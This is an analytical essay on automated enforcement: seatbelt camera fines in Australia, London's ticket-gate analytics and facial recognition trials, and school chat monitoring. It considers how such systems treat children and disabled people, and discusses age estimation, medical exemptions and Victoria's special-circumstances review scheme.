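### A duty to ensure

Australia's model road rules say that a driver must "ensure" that each passenger aged 16 or over is wearing a seatbelt properly, and every state and territory has some version of this rule. Separate rules cover younger passengers. The duty applies while the car is moving or is stationary but not parked. Read literally, it requires that these passengers actually stay properly belted for the whole journey, and Brown and Raj say it is unclear what a driver has to do to meet it.

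In Queensland, 63 per cent of the seatbelt notices sent to drivers in 2022–23 were for a passenger's belt. Nearly 75 per cent of all seatbelt notices in the state were for a belt worn incorrectly rather than not worn. Incorrect wearing was also more common in Western Australia, where cameras detected more than 88,000 people wearing a belt incorrectly and 26,800 wearing none during a warning period in 2025, according to the Western Australian Government's *Live now. Fines and demerit points apply*.

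In New South Wales the share is higher still. Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026) summarises a report by the NRMA, a motoring organisation and insurer. The state issued 132,755 seatbelt fines in 2024–25. Cameras detected 126,728 of them, and 88 per cent of the camera fines were for incorrect wear. The total had risen by 2,357 per cent in a year, which implies about 5,400 fines the year before. Fines rose because cameras detected an offence that had always been common but that police officers at the roadside had seldom seen.

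Incorrect wear is also the breach that a driver is least likely to notice. Modern cars usually sound a chime when a passenger's belt is unbuckled, but not when the passenger has buckled it and slipped the strap under an arm. The driver would have to look across to check the strap, then look again later. Brown and Raj object that this would distract the driver, and that Queensland itself warns drivers in its safety advice against attending to children in the back seat.

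A driver who did not know may also have no legal excuse. Brown and Raj read Queensland's Criminal Code as excluding the excuses of accident, lack of will, mistake and emergency for regulatory offences. Their reading is open to doubt because they also describe the seatbelt offence as a "simple" offence, and the Code classes simple offences as criminal offences, separate from regulatory ones. If that classification applies, the driver may still be able to rely on those excuses.

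These defences would not all be equally useful. Lack of will normally covers involuntary acts. Brown and Raj suggest extending it to a passenger's movements, which seems strained because the driver is charged with failing to ensure something. Accident fits better, since it would excuse a driver who did not foresee that the passenger would move the belt, if an ordinary person would not have foreseen it either. It would help the first time this happened, but probably not after several times, when the driver could be expected to foresee it.

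At least one court has sided with the driver. ABC News reported the case of Hugo Burton, whose passenger moved the seatbelt under his own arm during the trip. Burton argued that constantly monitoring his passenger would have been infeasible and possibly unsafe. Magistrate Kerry Magee agreed that it was not reasonable to expect him to keep looking across. The decision suggests what "ensure" might sensibly mean, although a magistrate's ruling does not bind other courts.

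### Western Australia's year of seatbelt fines

Western Australia began issuing fines from its new cameras on 8 October 2025. The Western Australian Government's *Seatbelts* lists a penalty of A$550 and four demerit points for a driver with one unrestrained passenger. A passenger with the belt under the arm or off the shoulder counts as unrestrained. A driver who wears no belt gets the same penalty. Points double on certain holiday dates, so Lisa, the Perth mother whose daughter tucked the belt under her arm, lost eight points for one photograph.

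A driver can lose a licence quickly under those rules. Kirk describes another mother, Janine, whose daughter wore the seatbelt under her arm twice in two days. Janine, who had no points beforehand, received 16 points and fines of more than A$1,000. She said she was the only person in her family with a job.

*'Grossly Unfair'* (McArthur, Kordic and Mitsopoulos, 2026) reports that Lisa's father, Ross Taylor, spent over an hour on hold trying to appeal her fine and then offered to help other drivers with theirs. Taylor, who described himself as "just a very cross grandad", pointed out that someone caught at up to 29 km/h over the speed limit would pay A$400 and lose three points, a smaller penalty than a driver gets when a passenger drops a strap. A disability support worker told the same reporters that she might lose her licence over a client's seatbelt.

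By early March 2026 the state had sent about 36,000 seatbelt notices, and Adrian Warner, the Road Safety Commissioner, had ordered a review of the penalties. One question for the review was whether the state could transfer a fine from the driver to the passenger who committed the breach. Warner said that police officers exercise discretion and that "it's hard for cameras to do that". Bunch reported in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* that in April the road safety minister, Reece Whitby, expressed some sympathy for drivers who have to watch the road and not their passengers.

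The state does not appear to have published an outcome. At the end of November 2026, Taylor, by then the coordinator of the Seatbelt Advocacy Group, was still complaining on the radio about fines for passengers who hand a dummy to a baby or pick something up off the floor. He put the total at roughly 85,000.

In September, WhichCar reported that police had dropped hundreds of the fines because they had trouble proving that drivers knew about their passengers' belts. That reason is odd if the driver's duty is absolute, since knowledge would then be irrelevant. A likely explanation is that Western Australia's Criminal Code allows an honest and reasonable mistake as an excuse for offences generally, which Queensland's does not on Brown and Raj's reading. A driver who checked the belt and believed it was still in place can raise that excuse, and the prosecution must then disprove it. The police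 commissioner, Col Blanch, said that prosecutors were dropping cases where drivers had reasonable defences, but warned that people could not just make up a story.

Lack of knowledge may matter a good deal if a driver contests the notice, but a driver in the same position who trusts it pays A$550. In *AI Camera Fines Dropped*, Freeman (2026) asked on behalf of the state opposition what the government would say to the thousands who had simply paid. The question is fair, even though an opposition politician has every reason to press it.

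### The case for fining the driver

Governments reply that people die without seatbelts. The Queensland government says that a person who is not properly restrained is nine times more likely to be killed in a collision. Western Australia's road safety pages put the share of people killed in crashes who were not wearing a belt at 17 per cent on one page and 20 per cent on another, presumably for different five-year periods. If about 2 per cent of people travel without a proper belt, those shares imply a risk of death around ten times higher, which is close to Queensland's figure. Some of the difference probably comes from other habits, as people who leave their belts off may also be more likely to speed or drink. Mark Folkard, a Labor member of parliament and former police officer, defended the law by recalling rollovers in which three people died, none of them wearing a belt.

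The second part of the argument is that only the driver can insist on seatbelts, by refusing to start the car. In the NRMA's survey, 33 per cent of respondents said they would still drive if a passenger over 16 was not wearing a seatbelt correctly. A fine gives these drivers a reason to speak up and makes it easier to do so without seeming to nag.

This is a strong argument for a duty at the start of the journey, but a much weaker one once the car is on a freeway, when the driver may not see the strap move and cannot safely stop to fix it. Most of the deaths that governments cite are of people wearing no belt, whereas most of the fines are for belts worn incorrectly. Wearing a belt under the arm is also dangerous, because it puts the force of a crash on the ribs and abdomen, but the published shares do not show how many people die this way.

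The model rule exempts bus and taxi drivers. A taxi driver can refuse to set off just as a parent can, so legislators have evidently accepted that some drivers should not be held responsible for the adults they carry.

### Changing who pays, and when

The NRMA wants drivers in New South Wales to be able to nominate an adult passenger, who would then pay the fine. Western Australia already has an offence for unrestrained passengers aged 16 or over, with a fine of A$550 and no demerit points. But its cameras don't record the passenger's name, and only the driver can easily supply it. Nomination would therefore extend the reasoning in *O'Halloran* from the owner to the driver. Because the passenger loses no points, some drivers would be tempted to name a willing friend or spouse who wasn't in the car, although the photograph would make this riskier than it is with a speeding ticket.

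Nomination would clearly help drivers like Burton, because the penalty would go to the person who moved the belt. It would not help Lisa or Janine, since the state can hardly fine a young child. It could also give drivers less reason to insist on seat belts, unless they stayed liable for setting off with a passenger who was plainly unbelted.

The due diligence defence that Brown and Raj want deals with that problem more directly, because it requires drivers to check the belts at departure, when they can exercise care. Taylor, the cross grandfather, accepts that every driver should make such a check. Proof is again the difficulty, since a driver who never looked can claim to have checked.

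Whether the belt was buckled partly settles the question. If the passenger is wearing no belt, the driver probably ignored a chime or never asked, and it seems reasonable to expect some evidence of a check. If the belt is fastened but the strap is under the arm, the driver's story is at least plausible. An official who accepted that story without much corroboration would let off some careless drivers, but would no longer treat parents who had done everything they could in the same way as careless drivers.

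Warning drivers before fining them is the remedy with the most evidence. Western Australia sent caution notices for several months before it issued fines. Between February and August 2025, seatbelt offences fell by 34 per cent at the trailer-mounted cameras and by 41 per cent at the fixed ones, according to the Western Australian Government's *Safety camera enforcement to start 8 October*. Drivers knew that fines were coming, so the fall does not show that warnings would work without them. Whitby later told the Albany Advertiser that offences had fallen by 75 per cent towards the end of 2025, after the fines began, which suggests that the fines had their own effect.

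The state used the same approach again in June 2026, when it issued only cautions for seatbelt and phone offences, but not for speeding, during the first six months of new cameras on the Mitchell Freeway. These caution periods protect drivers when a camera is new, but they do not help someone whose passenger first moves a seatbelt strap a year later. The penalty review was due to consider a more lasting version, in which a first offence would bring a period of probation instead of a fine or demerit points.

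A personal warning of that kind would also change what the driver knows. A parent may not know that a daughter slips the strap under her arm on long drives. After the first letter, the parent can move her to the back seat, try a different restraint or stop somewhere safe to check. If a camera photographs her doing it again a month later, the state has a much better reason to ask what the parent did about it.

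## Children

Western Australia fines the driver when a child slips out of a seatbelt strap, partly because it could not realistically fine the child. Criminal law in most countries sets an age below which nobody can commit an offence, whatever they did or intended. Sensors seldom have information about age, so they can flag children too young to be convicted.

### When a child can commit an offence

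The minimum age of criminal responsibility in England is 10. British Transport Police's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) gives 10 as the age for the whole United Kingdom, but Scotland raised its minimum to 12 in 2021. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child recommended in 2019 that every country set the minimum at 14 or higher. It cited research showing that the frontal cortex is still developing at 12 and 13, and concluded that children of that age are unlikely to understand the impact of their actions or follow a criminal trial.

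In much of Australia, criminal responsibility starts at 10, but courts presume that children aged 10 to 13 lack the capacity for it. This presumption is called *doli incapax*, roughly "incapable of wrongdoing". To rebut it, the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the child knew the conduct was seriously wrong, not just naughty.

In *RP v The Queen* (2016), the High Court of Australia held that prosecutors cannot rely on the act alone to prove that a child under 14 knew it was seriously wrong, however obvious that would be to an adult. They need evidence about the particular child, such as their upbringing, progress at school and understanding. RP was about eleven and a half at the time of the alleged offences, which were very serious, and the court overturned his convictions because the prosecution had produced too little evidence of this kind. Camera footage provides almost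 no such evidence, because it records the act. Even footage of a child running away adds little, since children also run away to avoid being told off.

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a child between 10 and 14 is responsible for an offence only if the child knew the conduct was wrong. The Code makes no exception for offences of strict or absolute liability, which need no guilty mind. A court therefore has to consider what a twelve-year-old understood even where it would not ask the same about an adult.

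England had the same presumption until Parliament abolished it in 1998. Ministers argued that ten-year-olds plainly know right from wrong and that the rule was getting in the way of justice. The UN committee also dislikes the presumption, but because it thinks assessing children one by one leaves too much to the court's discretion and leads to discrimination. It would prefer a single, higher age. A machine could in principle apply a single age, but the Australian test requires somebody to find out what the child understood.

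### The ticket gates at Willesden Green

Transport for London's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* describes a trial of video analysis at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, between October 2022 and September 2023. Software examined live images from the station's existing cameras, which were about 20 years old, and alerted supervisors to things like a person on the track or an abandoned bag. It also counted people who jumped over the ticket gates, crawled under them, pushed them open or "tailgated" (followed another passenger through on one payment).

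Fare evasion produced more than 26,000 of the trial's roughly 44,000 alerts, with over 300 on some days. Revenue staff were meant to acknowledge each one, but there were too many, and the project team considered the detections highly accurate, so it set the system to acknowledge them automatically.

The team soon noticed that many of the tailgaters were children following a parent through the gate, and that alerts spiked during the school run. The software had detected the tailgating correctly, but children under 11 travel free on the Underground with a paying adult, so most of the younger ones probably owed nothing. Tailgating is a reasonable sign of fare evasion in an adult but a very poor one in a young child accompanied by a parent.

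Transport for London fixed this by marking the parent-and-child alerts "Invalid" and configuring the software to ignore tailgating by anyone shorter than the gate. Under the trial's definitions, "Invalid" meant that the software had detected the behaviour incorrectly. Staff could also mark an alert "Valid (No Action Required)" if the detection was correct but called for no response, such as when a member of staff entered a restricted area. That label fits a child following a parent much better. The choice matters if anyone uses the labels to improve the system, because an engineer who saw thousands of "Invalid" alerts would try to make the software better at recognising tailgating, which it could already do, when the mistake was treating all tailgating as evasion.

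Adults may not take e-scooters on the Underground because of the fire risk, but the software could not tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter, and it had similar trouble with bicycles. The scooter and bicycle detectors accounted for 644 of the 720 alerts in the crime and anti-social behaviour category, and the team switched both off after several months. The team could use height to separate most small children from adults at the gates, but it apparently found nothing equivalent for scooters. It also had less reason to keep these detectors, because staff at Willesden Green had never raised bikes and scooters as a concern, whereas fare evasion costs the authority money.

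These flags do not seem to have harmed any child. Station staff did not receive the fare alerts, because the authority and the unions worried that confronting passengers would lead to violence. In the second half of the trial, the team unblurred the faces of suspected evaders to catch persistent offenders, but it ran out of time before building a case against anyone. If the alerts had led directly to penalty notices, many parents would have received one for taking a child to school.

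### Facial recognition at London Bridge

City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* reports that the flagged children were at Willesden Green, although its headline gives the impression that a second London system made the same mistake. The London Bridge trial, which began on 11 February 2026, uses a different technology for a different purpose. British Transport Police compare the faces of people crossing the concourse with a watchlist of people wanted by the police or the courts, or subject to court orders. If the software finds a possible match, an officer compares the image with the person and decides whether to speak to them.

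The police draw up a watchlist before they switch the camera on, and the system looks for the people on it rather than for breaches of a rule. The question of a child's responsibility therefore comes up when the police decide whom to list. Their equality assessment requires a senior officer to approve the inclusion of anyone aged 13 to 17, after weighing the seriousness of the offence, public safety and the risk of misidentification. The force has excluded children under 13 for the length of the pilot because, it says, adding one would require extra legal advice, which it cannot get quickly enough.

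The exclusion also avoids a technical weakness. Face matching is markedly less accurate for children under 13. Matching is also more likely to fail when the police compare a face with a childhood photograph more than five years old, such as when they compare a sixteen-year-old with a custody photograph taken at age ten.

Other forces have been less strict. Wilding and Dathan's *Police forces use facial recognition to track children as young as 12* found that under-18s had appeared at least 1,600 times on the watchlists of forces that routinely use the technology. South Wales Police accounted for 632 of these, six of them under 13. Across nine Metropolitan Police deployments, the average watchlist contained 105 under-18s. These figures do not show how many children the police suspected of anything, because watchlists can also include missing people and victims of crime, and no force gave a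 breakdown.

By June 2026 the station trial had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The campaign group called the figures laughable. The police's published FAQ cites a rate of roughly one error in 230,000, based on the Metropolitan Police's experience, so one false alert is about what they had led people to expect. The lack of any correct match is the poor result, although the watchlist covered only people of interest to the railway police. In August Transport for London (2026) announced that the trial would extend to Underground stations for four months.

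The cameras scan young children even when the watchlist excludes them, because the software has to process a face to identify it. The police delete non-matching images immediately and offer another route through the station, but a nine-year-old on a school trip is unlikely to take it.

### A joke in a school chat

American schools use software to scan what pupils write on school accounts. In 2025 the Associated Press reported on a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose classmates had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. The school's monitoring program, Gaggle, flagged the message, and the police arrested her that morning. They questioned and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological evaluation and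 20 days at an alternative school.

Her mother agreed that the remark was wrong but said that, in context, it was not a threat. The remark reads very differently without the earlier teasing. The girl's state of mind also mattered legally, and thirteen-year-olds often misjudge how others will take a joke. Two months before her arrest, in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state cannot punish someone for a threat unless they were at least reckless about how others would take it.

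People made the arrest, not the software, and several adults could have stopped the process. But Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report threats of mass violence to the police, which discouraged staff from discussing the message with her parents instead. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated it as a teachable moment.

Educators told the Associated Press that such monitoring has saved lives, and a program probably does sometimes find a suicidal message no adult would have seen. That is a good reason to have a counsellor look at the flags, but a much weaker reason to send them to the police, particularly given how many are mistaken. In Lawrence, Kansas, school officials decided that almost two-thirds of about 1,200 flagged incidents were not a problem, and more than 200 of those were false alarms about homework.

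### Estimating age from a face

If software could tell how old people are, it might exempt children automatically. The best evidence on whether it can is *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested developers' algorithms on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. In the August 2025 update, the better algorithms misjudged the age of people between 18 and 24 by an average of two to three years. Errors varied a good deal with the type of photograph, and one algorithm was off by 2.8 years on arrest photographs and 10.5 years on visa photographs.

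Figures for children are scarcer. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reported in October 2024 that the British company Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16, at 1.88 years. The same algorithm had a true positive rate of 0.57 for that age group, so it missed 43% of the teenagers it should have recognised. Average errors and the gaps between demographic groups were still falling in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

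An average error of about two years is large compared with the four years between 10 and 14. Suppose an algorithm is wrong by two years on average, guesses too high as often as too low, and makes errors that follow a bell curve. The standard deviation is then about 2.5 years (the average error multiplied by the square root of π/2). With the threshold at 14, a child on their twelfth birthday has a 21 per cent chance of appearing to be 14 or older, and so of being treated as too old for the Australian presumption. On their thirteenth birthday the chance is 34 per cent. The same percentages apply to children turning eight and nine if the threshold is 10.

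The usual answer is a safety margin. To wrongly include only one in a hundred children just under 14, the system would have to exempt everyone who looked younger than about 20, including roughly three-quarters of people who had just turned 18. For a threshold of 10, it would have to exempt everyone who looked younger than about 16, including roughly three-quarters of fourteen-year-olds.

British shops allow a similar margin when they sell alcohol by asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. This works because a 22-year-old can show a driving licence and still buy alcohol. An unstaffed gate has nobody to check identification, so the operator has to choose between accusing some children and letting off many young adults.

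Real errors probably do not follow a bell curve neatly. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that an average error does not show how many people the software judges to be much older than they are, and it would fail children in that group most badly. They also found that accuracy depends strongly on sex, region of birth and image quality. NIST notes that its border photographs, which average only 38 pixels between the eyes, often have bad angles and poor lighting. Immigration officers took those photographs with webcams, and a camera on a station ceiling will usually take worse ones.

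In England, a perfect age estimate would settle whether a child is old enough to commit an offence, because the minimum age is ten. In most of Australia, it would establish only that an eleven-year-old was entitled to the rebuttable presumption that a child lacks criminal capacity.

### Who gains from an exemption

Height is a cruder measure than estimated age, but it may work better at a ticket gate. Suppose the system ignores anyone shorter than a 1.2-metre gate. A typical six-year-old is shorter than that, but a typical eight-year-old is not, so the rule would still flag many children who travel free. It would also miss some short children who should have paid, losing a child's fare each time. An adult could do little to exploit the rule except crouch behind another passenger, which people in the station could see and the detector for people crawling under gates might catch.

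Adults have more to gain from an exemption for children where a child can break the rule for them. A shoplifter could hand the goods to a five-year-old if the shop's software ignored anyone under a metre tall. Under a long-standing legal rule, an adult who uses a child below the age of responsibility to commit a crime is personally guilty of it, as if the child were a tool. Software can follow a similar approach by dropping the accusation against the child but keeping the event, so that a person can look at what the adult was doing.

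An exemption for children sometimes rests on the adults' circumstances and has little to do with the child's capacity. Indian law allows a motorcyclist to carry one passenger, but many families who cannot afford a car ride with a child between the parents. When Kerala was about to start fining people with AI cameras in June 2023, its government announced that it would not, for the time being, penalise parents whose third rider was a child under 12, and it asked the national government to change the law. This spared poor families a fine for using their only means of travelling together. But the rule exists because overloaded motorcycles are dangerous, and the exemption removes the penalty when the extra passenger is a child.

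Kerala's age limit is also hard to apply from a photograph. A reviewer can easily distinguish a toddler from an adult, but not an eleven-year-old in a helmet from a thirteen-year-old. If officials give families the benefit of the doubt, as they probably should, the practical limit will be somewhat higher than 12.

The surveillance objection is much stronger against age estimation than against measuring height. A camera can compare a passenger's height with a gate while every face stays blurred, as faces were in the first part of the Willesden Green trial. Estimating age requires a clear view of the face, and the software has to examine everybody to exempt a few. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that it need not store the photograph or identify the person, which is an advantage over facial recognition. But estimates improve when the software also has an earlier picture of the same person at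 a known age, which gives operators a reason to keep pictures of children. Faces at Willesden Green were unblurred within a year, which suggests that a promise not to look at faces may not last once somebody finds a use for them.

Most enforcement does not need an algorithm to estimate age. To issue a penalty, an authority needs to know who the person is, and once it has a name it can usually get a date of birth, which is more accurate than any algorithm. Before that point, age matters mainly for avoiding pointless flags, and a rough rule such as height is often enough. An official can check the date of birth before sending anything. If the person is twelve, the official would then, in most of Australia, have to ask what the child had understood.

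## Disability and illness

Officials can look up a person's age, but no database shows as plainly what a disabled person could understand, control or physically manage at a given time. Disability can affect a breach in three ways. It can remove capacity, so that the person is not answerable for the act. It can leave capacity intact but make the rule slow, painful or impossible to follow. It can also make lawful conduct look like a breach, as when someone with a medical exemption travels without a seatbelt. People with exemptions have done nothing wrong, but they often have to make their case to the same office as people asking for leniency.

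### A support worker's four notices

Elli Figomnari, a disability support worker in Western Australia, feared losing her licence because of a client's seatbelt. McArthur and colleagues report that she received four notices in the post for breaches by a neurodivergent client she was driving. Each breach carried at least four demerit points, for a total of at least 16, and a driver with a full licence in the state normally loses it at 12. To the best of her knowledge, she had never received a demerit point in more than 20 years of driving.

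It is hard to say whether the client had capacity, because "neurodivergent" covers a wide range of people. Someone with a severe intellectual disability may not understand what a seatbelt is for, while an autistic adult who finds the strap unbearable may understand its purpose fully. The state did not need to find out, because it holds the driver responsible for passengers. A finding that the client lacked capacity would clear the client of blame, but Figomnari would still have the points.

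A passenger's capacity would matter much more if the state let drivers transfer the fine to the passenger, as its Road Safety Commission has considered. Figomnari would keep her licence, but her passenger, who may be unable to read the notice, would owe A$550. A transfer scheme therefore needs a way to cancel the fine when the passenger lacks capacity.

Figomnari also has fewer options than most drivers. Under the rules of Australia's disability insurance scheme, a device that stops a client from interfering with a seatbelt can count as mechanical restraint, which providers may use only within strict limits. She could put the client in the back seat or, if funding were available, ask for a second worker.

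### When the rule is hard to follow

7NEWS's *Western Australia Parents Fined After Children Caught by AI Safety Cameras* (2026) quotes Lisa, the Perth mother whose fine was discussed earlier, as saying that the seatbelt was hurting her ten-year-old daughter and that the girl struggles with sensory problems. On that account, the girl moved the strap deliberately to stop the pain, so software that correctly identified her intention would make her look more culpable.

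Bleijie (2023), in *Traffic Infringement Notices; CFMEU and Office of Industrial Relations*, told the Queensland parliament about Sebastian, a ten-year-old with a severe disability. His father had received three or four fines because cameras photographed the boy when his seatbelt was not flush across his shoulder. Bleijie was deputy leader of the opposition and had a political reason to tell the story, but it illustrates a limit on deterrence. If a child cannot keep a strap in place, a fine can prompt his father to look for a better restraint, but once he has found the best one available, further fines only make it more expensive to take his son anywhere.

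A long-term condition, unlike a sudden seizure at the wheel, is present on every journey, so disabled people and those who drive them are especially likely to be issued several notices before the first one arrives.

### Exemption certificates

Australian law exempts people who cannot wear a seatbelt for medical reasons, if a doctor certifies this. In Western Australia, the certificate must give a specific qualifying medical reason, or state that the person's size, build or other physical characteristic makes it unreasonable to require a belt. The person must carry the certificate whenever they are in a vehicle. Under the Queensland Government's *Seatbelt rules*, a certificate lasts at most 12 months, after which the holder must see a doctor again.

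This arrangement depends on a police officer being at the car window to ask for the certificate. A camera records the seat belt and the number plate, and even a sharper picture would not show a certificate in the glovebox. The plate also identifies the car's owner, but the certificate holder may be riding in a friend's car.

Queensland therefore invites people to register their certificates. Staff reviewing an image can check exemption records, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024), which the consultancy IIS Partners prepared. They can easily find the record if the exempt person owns the car, but for a passenger they have only a face. The consultants had earlier asked the department to look into hiding passengers' faces on the notices. The department decided against this because the owner has to recognise the passenger to check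 whether an exemption applies. The state thus relies on the owner to link a passenger to an exemption when its staff cannot.

The Australian Medical Association's *Seatbelt exemptions must be registered to avoid fines* assured doctors that patients who registered their exemptions would not be fined. The state government is more cautious, saying that registration "may not always prevent" a camera fine. It also advises people to attach a copy of the certificate when they query a fine, even if the department already has one.

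An upload error in the register can also make exempt conduct look like a breach. Seniors Discount Club, a website for older Australians, gives a second-hand account of Jennifer, a cancer survivor whose exemption certificate had not been uploaded correctly. Late fees raised her fine to A$1,289.85 during a long online appeal.

The Daily Perspective's *When AI Gets It Wrong* (2026) describes a more extreme case, that of a Perth man with a rare bone cancer and a valid exemption. It is a weaker source, published by a now-closed site under the byline of an AI persona. The man reportedly received A$20,000 in fines and nearly 200 demerit points from Western Australia's cameras, most of which the state later withdrew. At A$550 each, that would be about 36 notices. If the account is right, nobody used the first successful challenge to stop the rest.

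The case of "Tina", a Perth woman whose name the reporter changed, is better documented and less clear-cut. Leach, who reported it in *Couple Slapped with $2,200 Penalty* (2026), saw a medical referral stating that a condition affected Tina's ability to wear a belt across her chest. The same camera photographed her four times in about three weeks with the strap under her arm, three times as the driver and once as her husband's passenger. All four notices arrived together in January, more than a month after the first photograph. The couple faced a total of A$2,200 in fines and 24 demerit points.

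Her husband, James, insists that a police officer would have let them go once Tina explained that she had a medical certificate, but that may be too hopeful. The report confirms a referral, not an exemption certificate, and the department rejected their first request for review. An officer could also have rejected her explanation at the roadside. But Tina would have learned on the first day which document she needed, and could have asked her doctor for it before the next trip.

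### Timed car parks

Many private car parks in Britain use cameras to read each car's number plate as it enters and leaves. The operator demands a charge if the visit exceeded the limit. The measured time includes finding a bay, getting out of the car and getting back in, all of which take some disabled people much longer.

Suppose a car park has a two-hour limit and a ten-minute grace period at the end, the minimum the industry's code generally requires. Two customers each shop for 110 minutes. One needs three minutes at either end and leaves after 116 minutes. The other has to assemble a wheelchair and later pack it away, so needs 12 minutes at either end. This customer leaves after 134 minutes, four minutes after the grace period ends, despite shopping for no longer than the first.

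A Blue Badge, the British parking permit for disabled people, has the same weakness as a seatbelt certificate. It belongs to a person, who may travel in any car, and it sits on the dashboard, where a warden can see it but a number plate camera does not detect it.

Drivers can also be penalised for paying slowly. In 2024 the company Excel Parking demanded £1,906 from Rosey Hudson, a driver in Derby who had paid for her parking but had repeatedly taken more than five minutes to do it. She blamed a poor phone signal. Someone with a tremor or failing eyesight could easily miss the same deadline. In February 2025 the industry changed its code to protect drivers in camera-monitored car parks who pay late but before they leave. The change should help people who struggle with the payment machine, but it doesn't give wheelchair users extra time to get out.

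### Tics and wandering eyes

Exam-monitoring software watches candidates through a webcam and flags behaviour that might indicate cheating, such as looking away from the screen, leaving the frame or making a noise. A candidate with Tourette syndrome may jerk their head or make involuntary sounds. Someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder may look around the room to think, and a blind candidate using a screen reader may not face the screen. All three are following the rules, but the software flags their behaviour, and a teacher then has to guess why it occurred.

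Institutions might accept some mistaken flags if the software caught many cheats. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans and colleagues tested whether it did at a Dutch university. They asked six of 30 volunteers to cheat and another five to act nervously while taking the test honestly. The software flagged none of the cheats, and a person who checked independently caught one. This result undercuts the assumption that odd movements are a good guide to dishonesty. However, the experiment was small, the volunteers were computing students who probably cheat more skilfully than most, and the product may have improved since. The experiment also did not measure how often the software flags disabled candidates.

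In October 2020, the software used for California's bar exam flagged more than 3,000 people, about a third of test takers, and the State Bar later cleared the great majority. With so many flags, reviewers have little time for each recording, and a disabled candidate whose tic is flagged depends on the reviewer to recognise it.

Some institutions are ending remote exams, mainly because of cheating. In December 2025 the ACCA, a global accountancy body based in London, announced that it would end most of its remote exams from March 2026. Candidates in an exam hall can explain their behaviour to an invigilator. But remote exams may have been the only practical option for people who are too ill to travel, and they will now depend on how readily the ACCA grants exceptions.

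### The duty to make reasonable adjustments

Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires employers, universities and businesses that serve the public to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. If a rule or practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, the organisation must take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage, and may not charge the disabled person for the cost. Service providers have to anticipate the needs of disabled people in general, so a car park operator cannot wait for a wheelchair user to complain before making adjustments.

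The duty fits timed parking well. An operator could let disabled customers enter their number plate at a desk and receive an extra half hour, or lengthen the grace period for everyone. The customer who left after 134 minutes would have a good argument that the operator should have done something like this, though a court would have to decide what was reasonable in that car park. Similarly, an exam board could switch off gaze flags, schedule breaks or provide a human invigilator.

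In Britain the duty also covers public authorities when they carry out functions such as enforcement. It could require an authority to accept an explanation by telephone from someone who cannot manage an online form. It doesn't let a disabled driver ignore a speed limit, because a reasonable step must preserve the rule's purpose.

Australia's Disability Discrimination Act 1992 also refers to reasonable adjustments, but it is harder to use. In *Sklavos v Australasian College of Dermatologists* (2017), a case about a doctor whose disability affected how he could be examined, the Full Federal Court required a causal link between the disability and the refusal to make an adjustment. An organisation that refuses everybody the same adjustment for administrative reasons may therefore escape liability. It is also unsettled whether a state provides a "service" when it sends someone a traffic fine.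 Figomnari and Tina would probably have a better chance under the rules on fines than under discrimination law.

### Victoria's special circumstances

The Australian state of Victoria has a dedicated procedure for people whose condition or situation contributed to the offence. Under the definition in Fines Victoria's *Special circumstances*, a person can ask for a review on several grounds:

- A mental or intellectual disability, disorder, disease or illness, or a serious addiction, contributed to a significantly reduced capacity to understand that the conduct was an offence or to control it.
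- Homelessness, or family violence against the person, contributed to a significantly reduced capacity to control the conduct.
- Long-term circumstances, which are not solely or mainly financial, make it impracticable to pay or otherwise deal with the fine.

According to WEstjustice (2020), a community legal centre, the earlier, stricter test required a mental illness to have left the person unable to understand or control their conduct. Very few people are completely unable to control whether they buy a train ticket. Under the present test, the condition need not be the only cause of the conduct, and an applicant can qualify despite having had some control.

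The Department of Justice and Community Safety's *Internal Review Guidelines* give the example of someone who overstays in a parking spot because they are homeless and asleep in the car. A camera that times parking would reliably detect the overstay. An official who knows why the car is there may withdraw the fine or replace it with a warning.

A driver who overstays because depression has slowed them down may qualify under the definition's first ground, but one slowed by arthritis does not, because arthritis is not a mental or intellectual condition. A severe physical disability can count under the last ground, but only if it prevents the person from dealing with the fine. The driver with arthritis would have to argue "exceptional circumstances", a separate ground for review. The scheme is built around reduced capacity, so it fits poorly when someone understood the rule but could not move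 fast enough.

Applicants normally need a letter or report from someone such as a doctor, psychologist or case worker, dated within the past 12 months unless the condition is permanent. The guidelines call for flexibility and note that homelessness is hard to prove. The agency has 90 days to decide, or up to 125 if it asks for more information. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the fine as withdrawn.

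Victoria Legal Aid's *How to apply for review on the basis of special circumstances* (2025) warns that demerit points for driving offences stay on the record even if the review succeeds. A driver who cites addiction, mental illness or disability will also have to undergo a medical review of their fitness to drive. The medical review is defensible, because somebody who could not control their driving may be dangerous. But a driver with well-managed bipolar disorder may decide that it is safer to pay a fine of a few hundred dollars than to disclose the diagnosis to the licensing authority.

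The scheme's take-up is difficult to judge. The Department of Justice and Community Safety's *Annual reports on the infringements system* explains that Victoria publishes yearly figures from every agency that issues fines. But the proportion of eligible people who apply can't be calculated from the number of applications, because nobody assesses the eligibility of people who pay or never open the envelope. The conditions that qualify someone for the scheme, such as psychosis or sleeping rough, also make it hard to obtain a report and meet a deadline.

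### Who has to know

A register of exemptions would spare some people fines, but they would have to tell the state about their condition before anyone had accused them of anything. They would lose some privacy, although they may lose more by waiting for a fine. Queensland's certificate must state that a medical condition or disability prevents the holder from wearing a seatbelt, and its published requirements do not include a diagnosis. A medical report for Victoria's review describes the nature, severity and duration of the illness and how it led to the offence.

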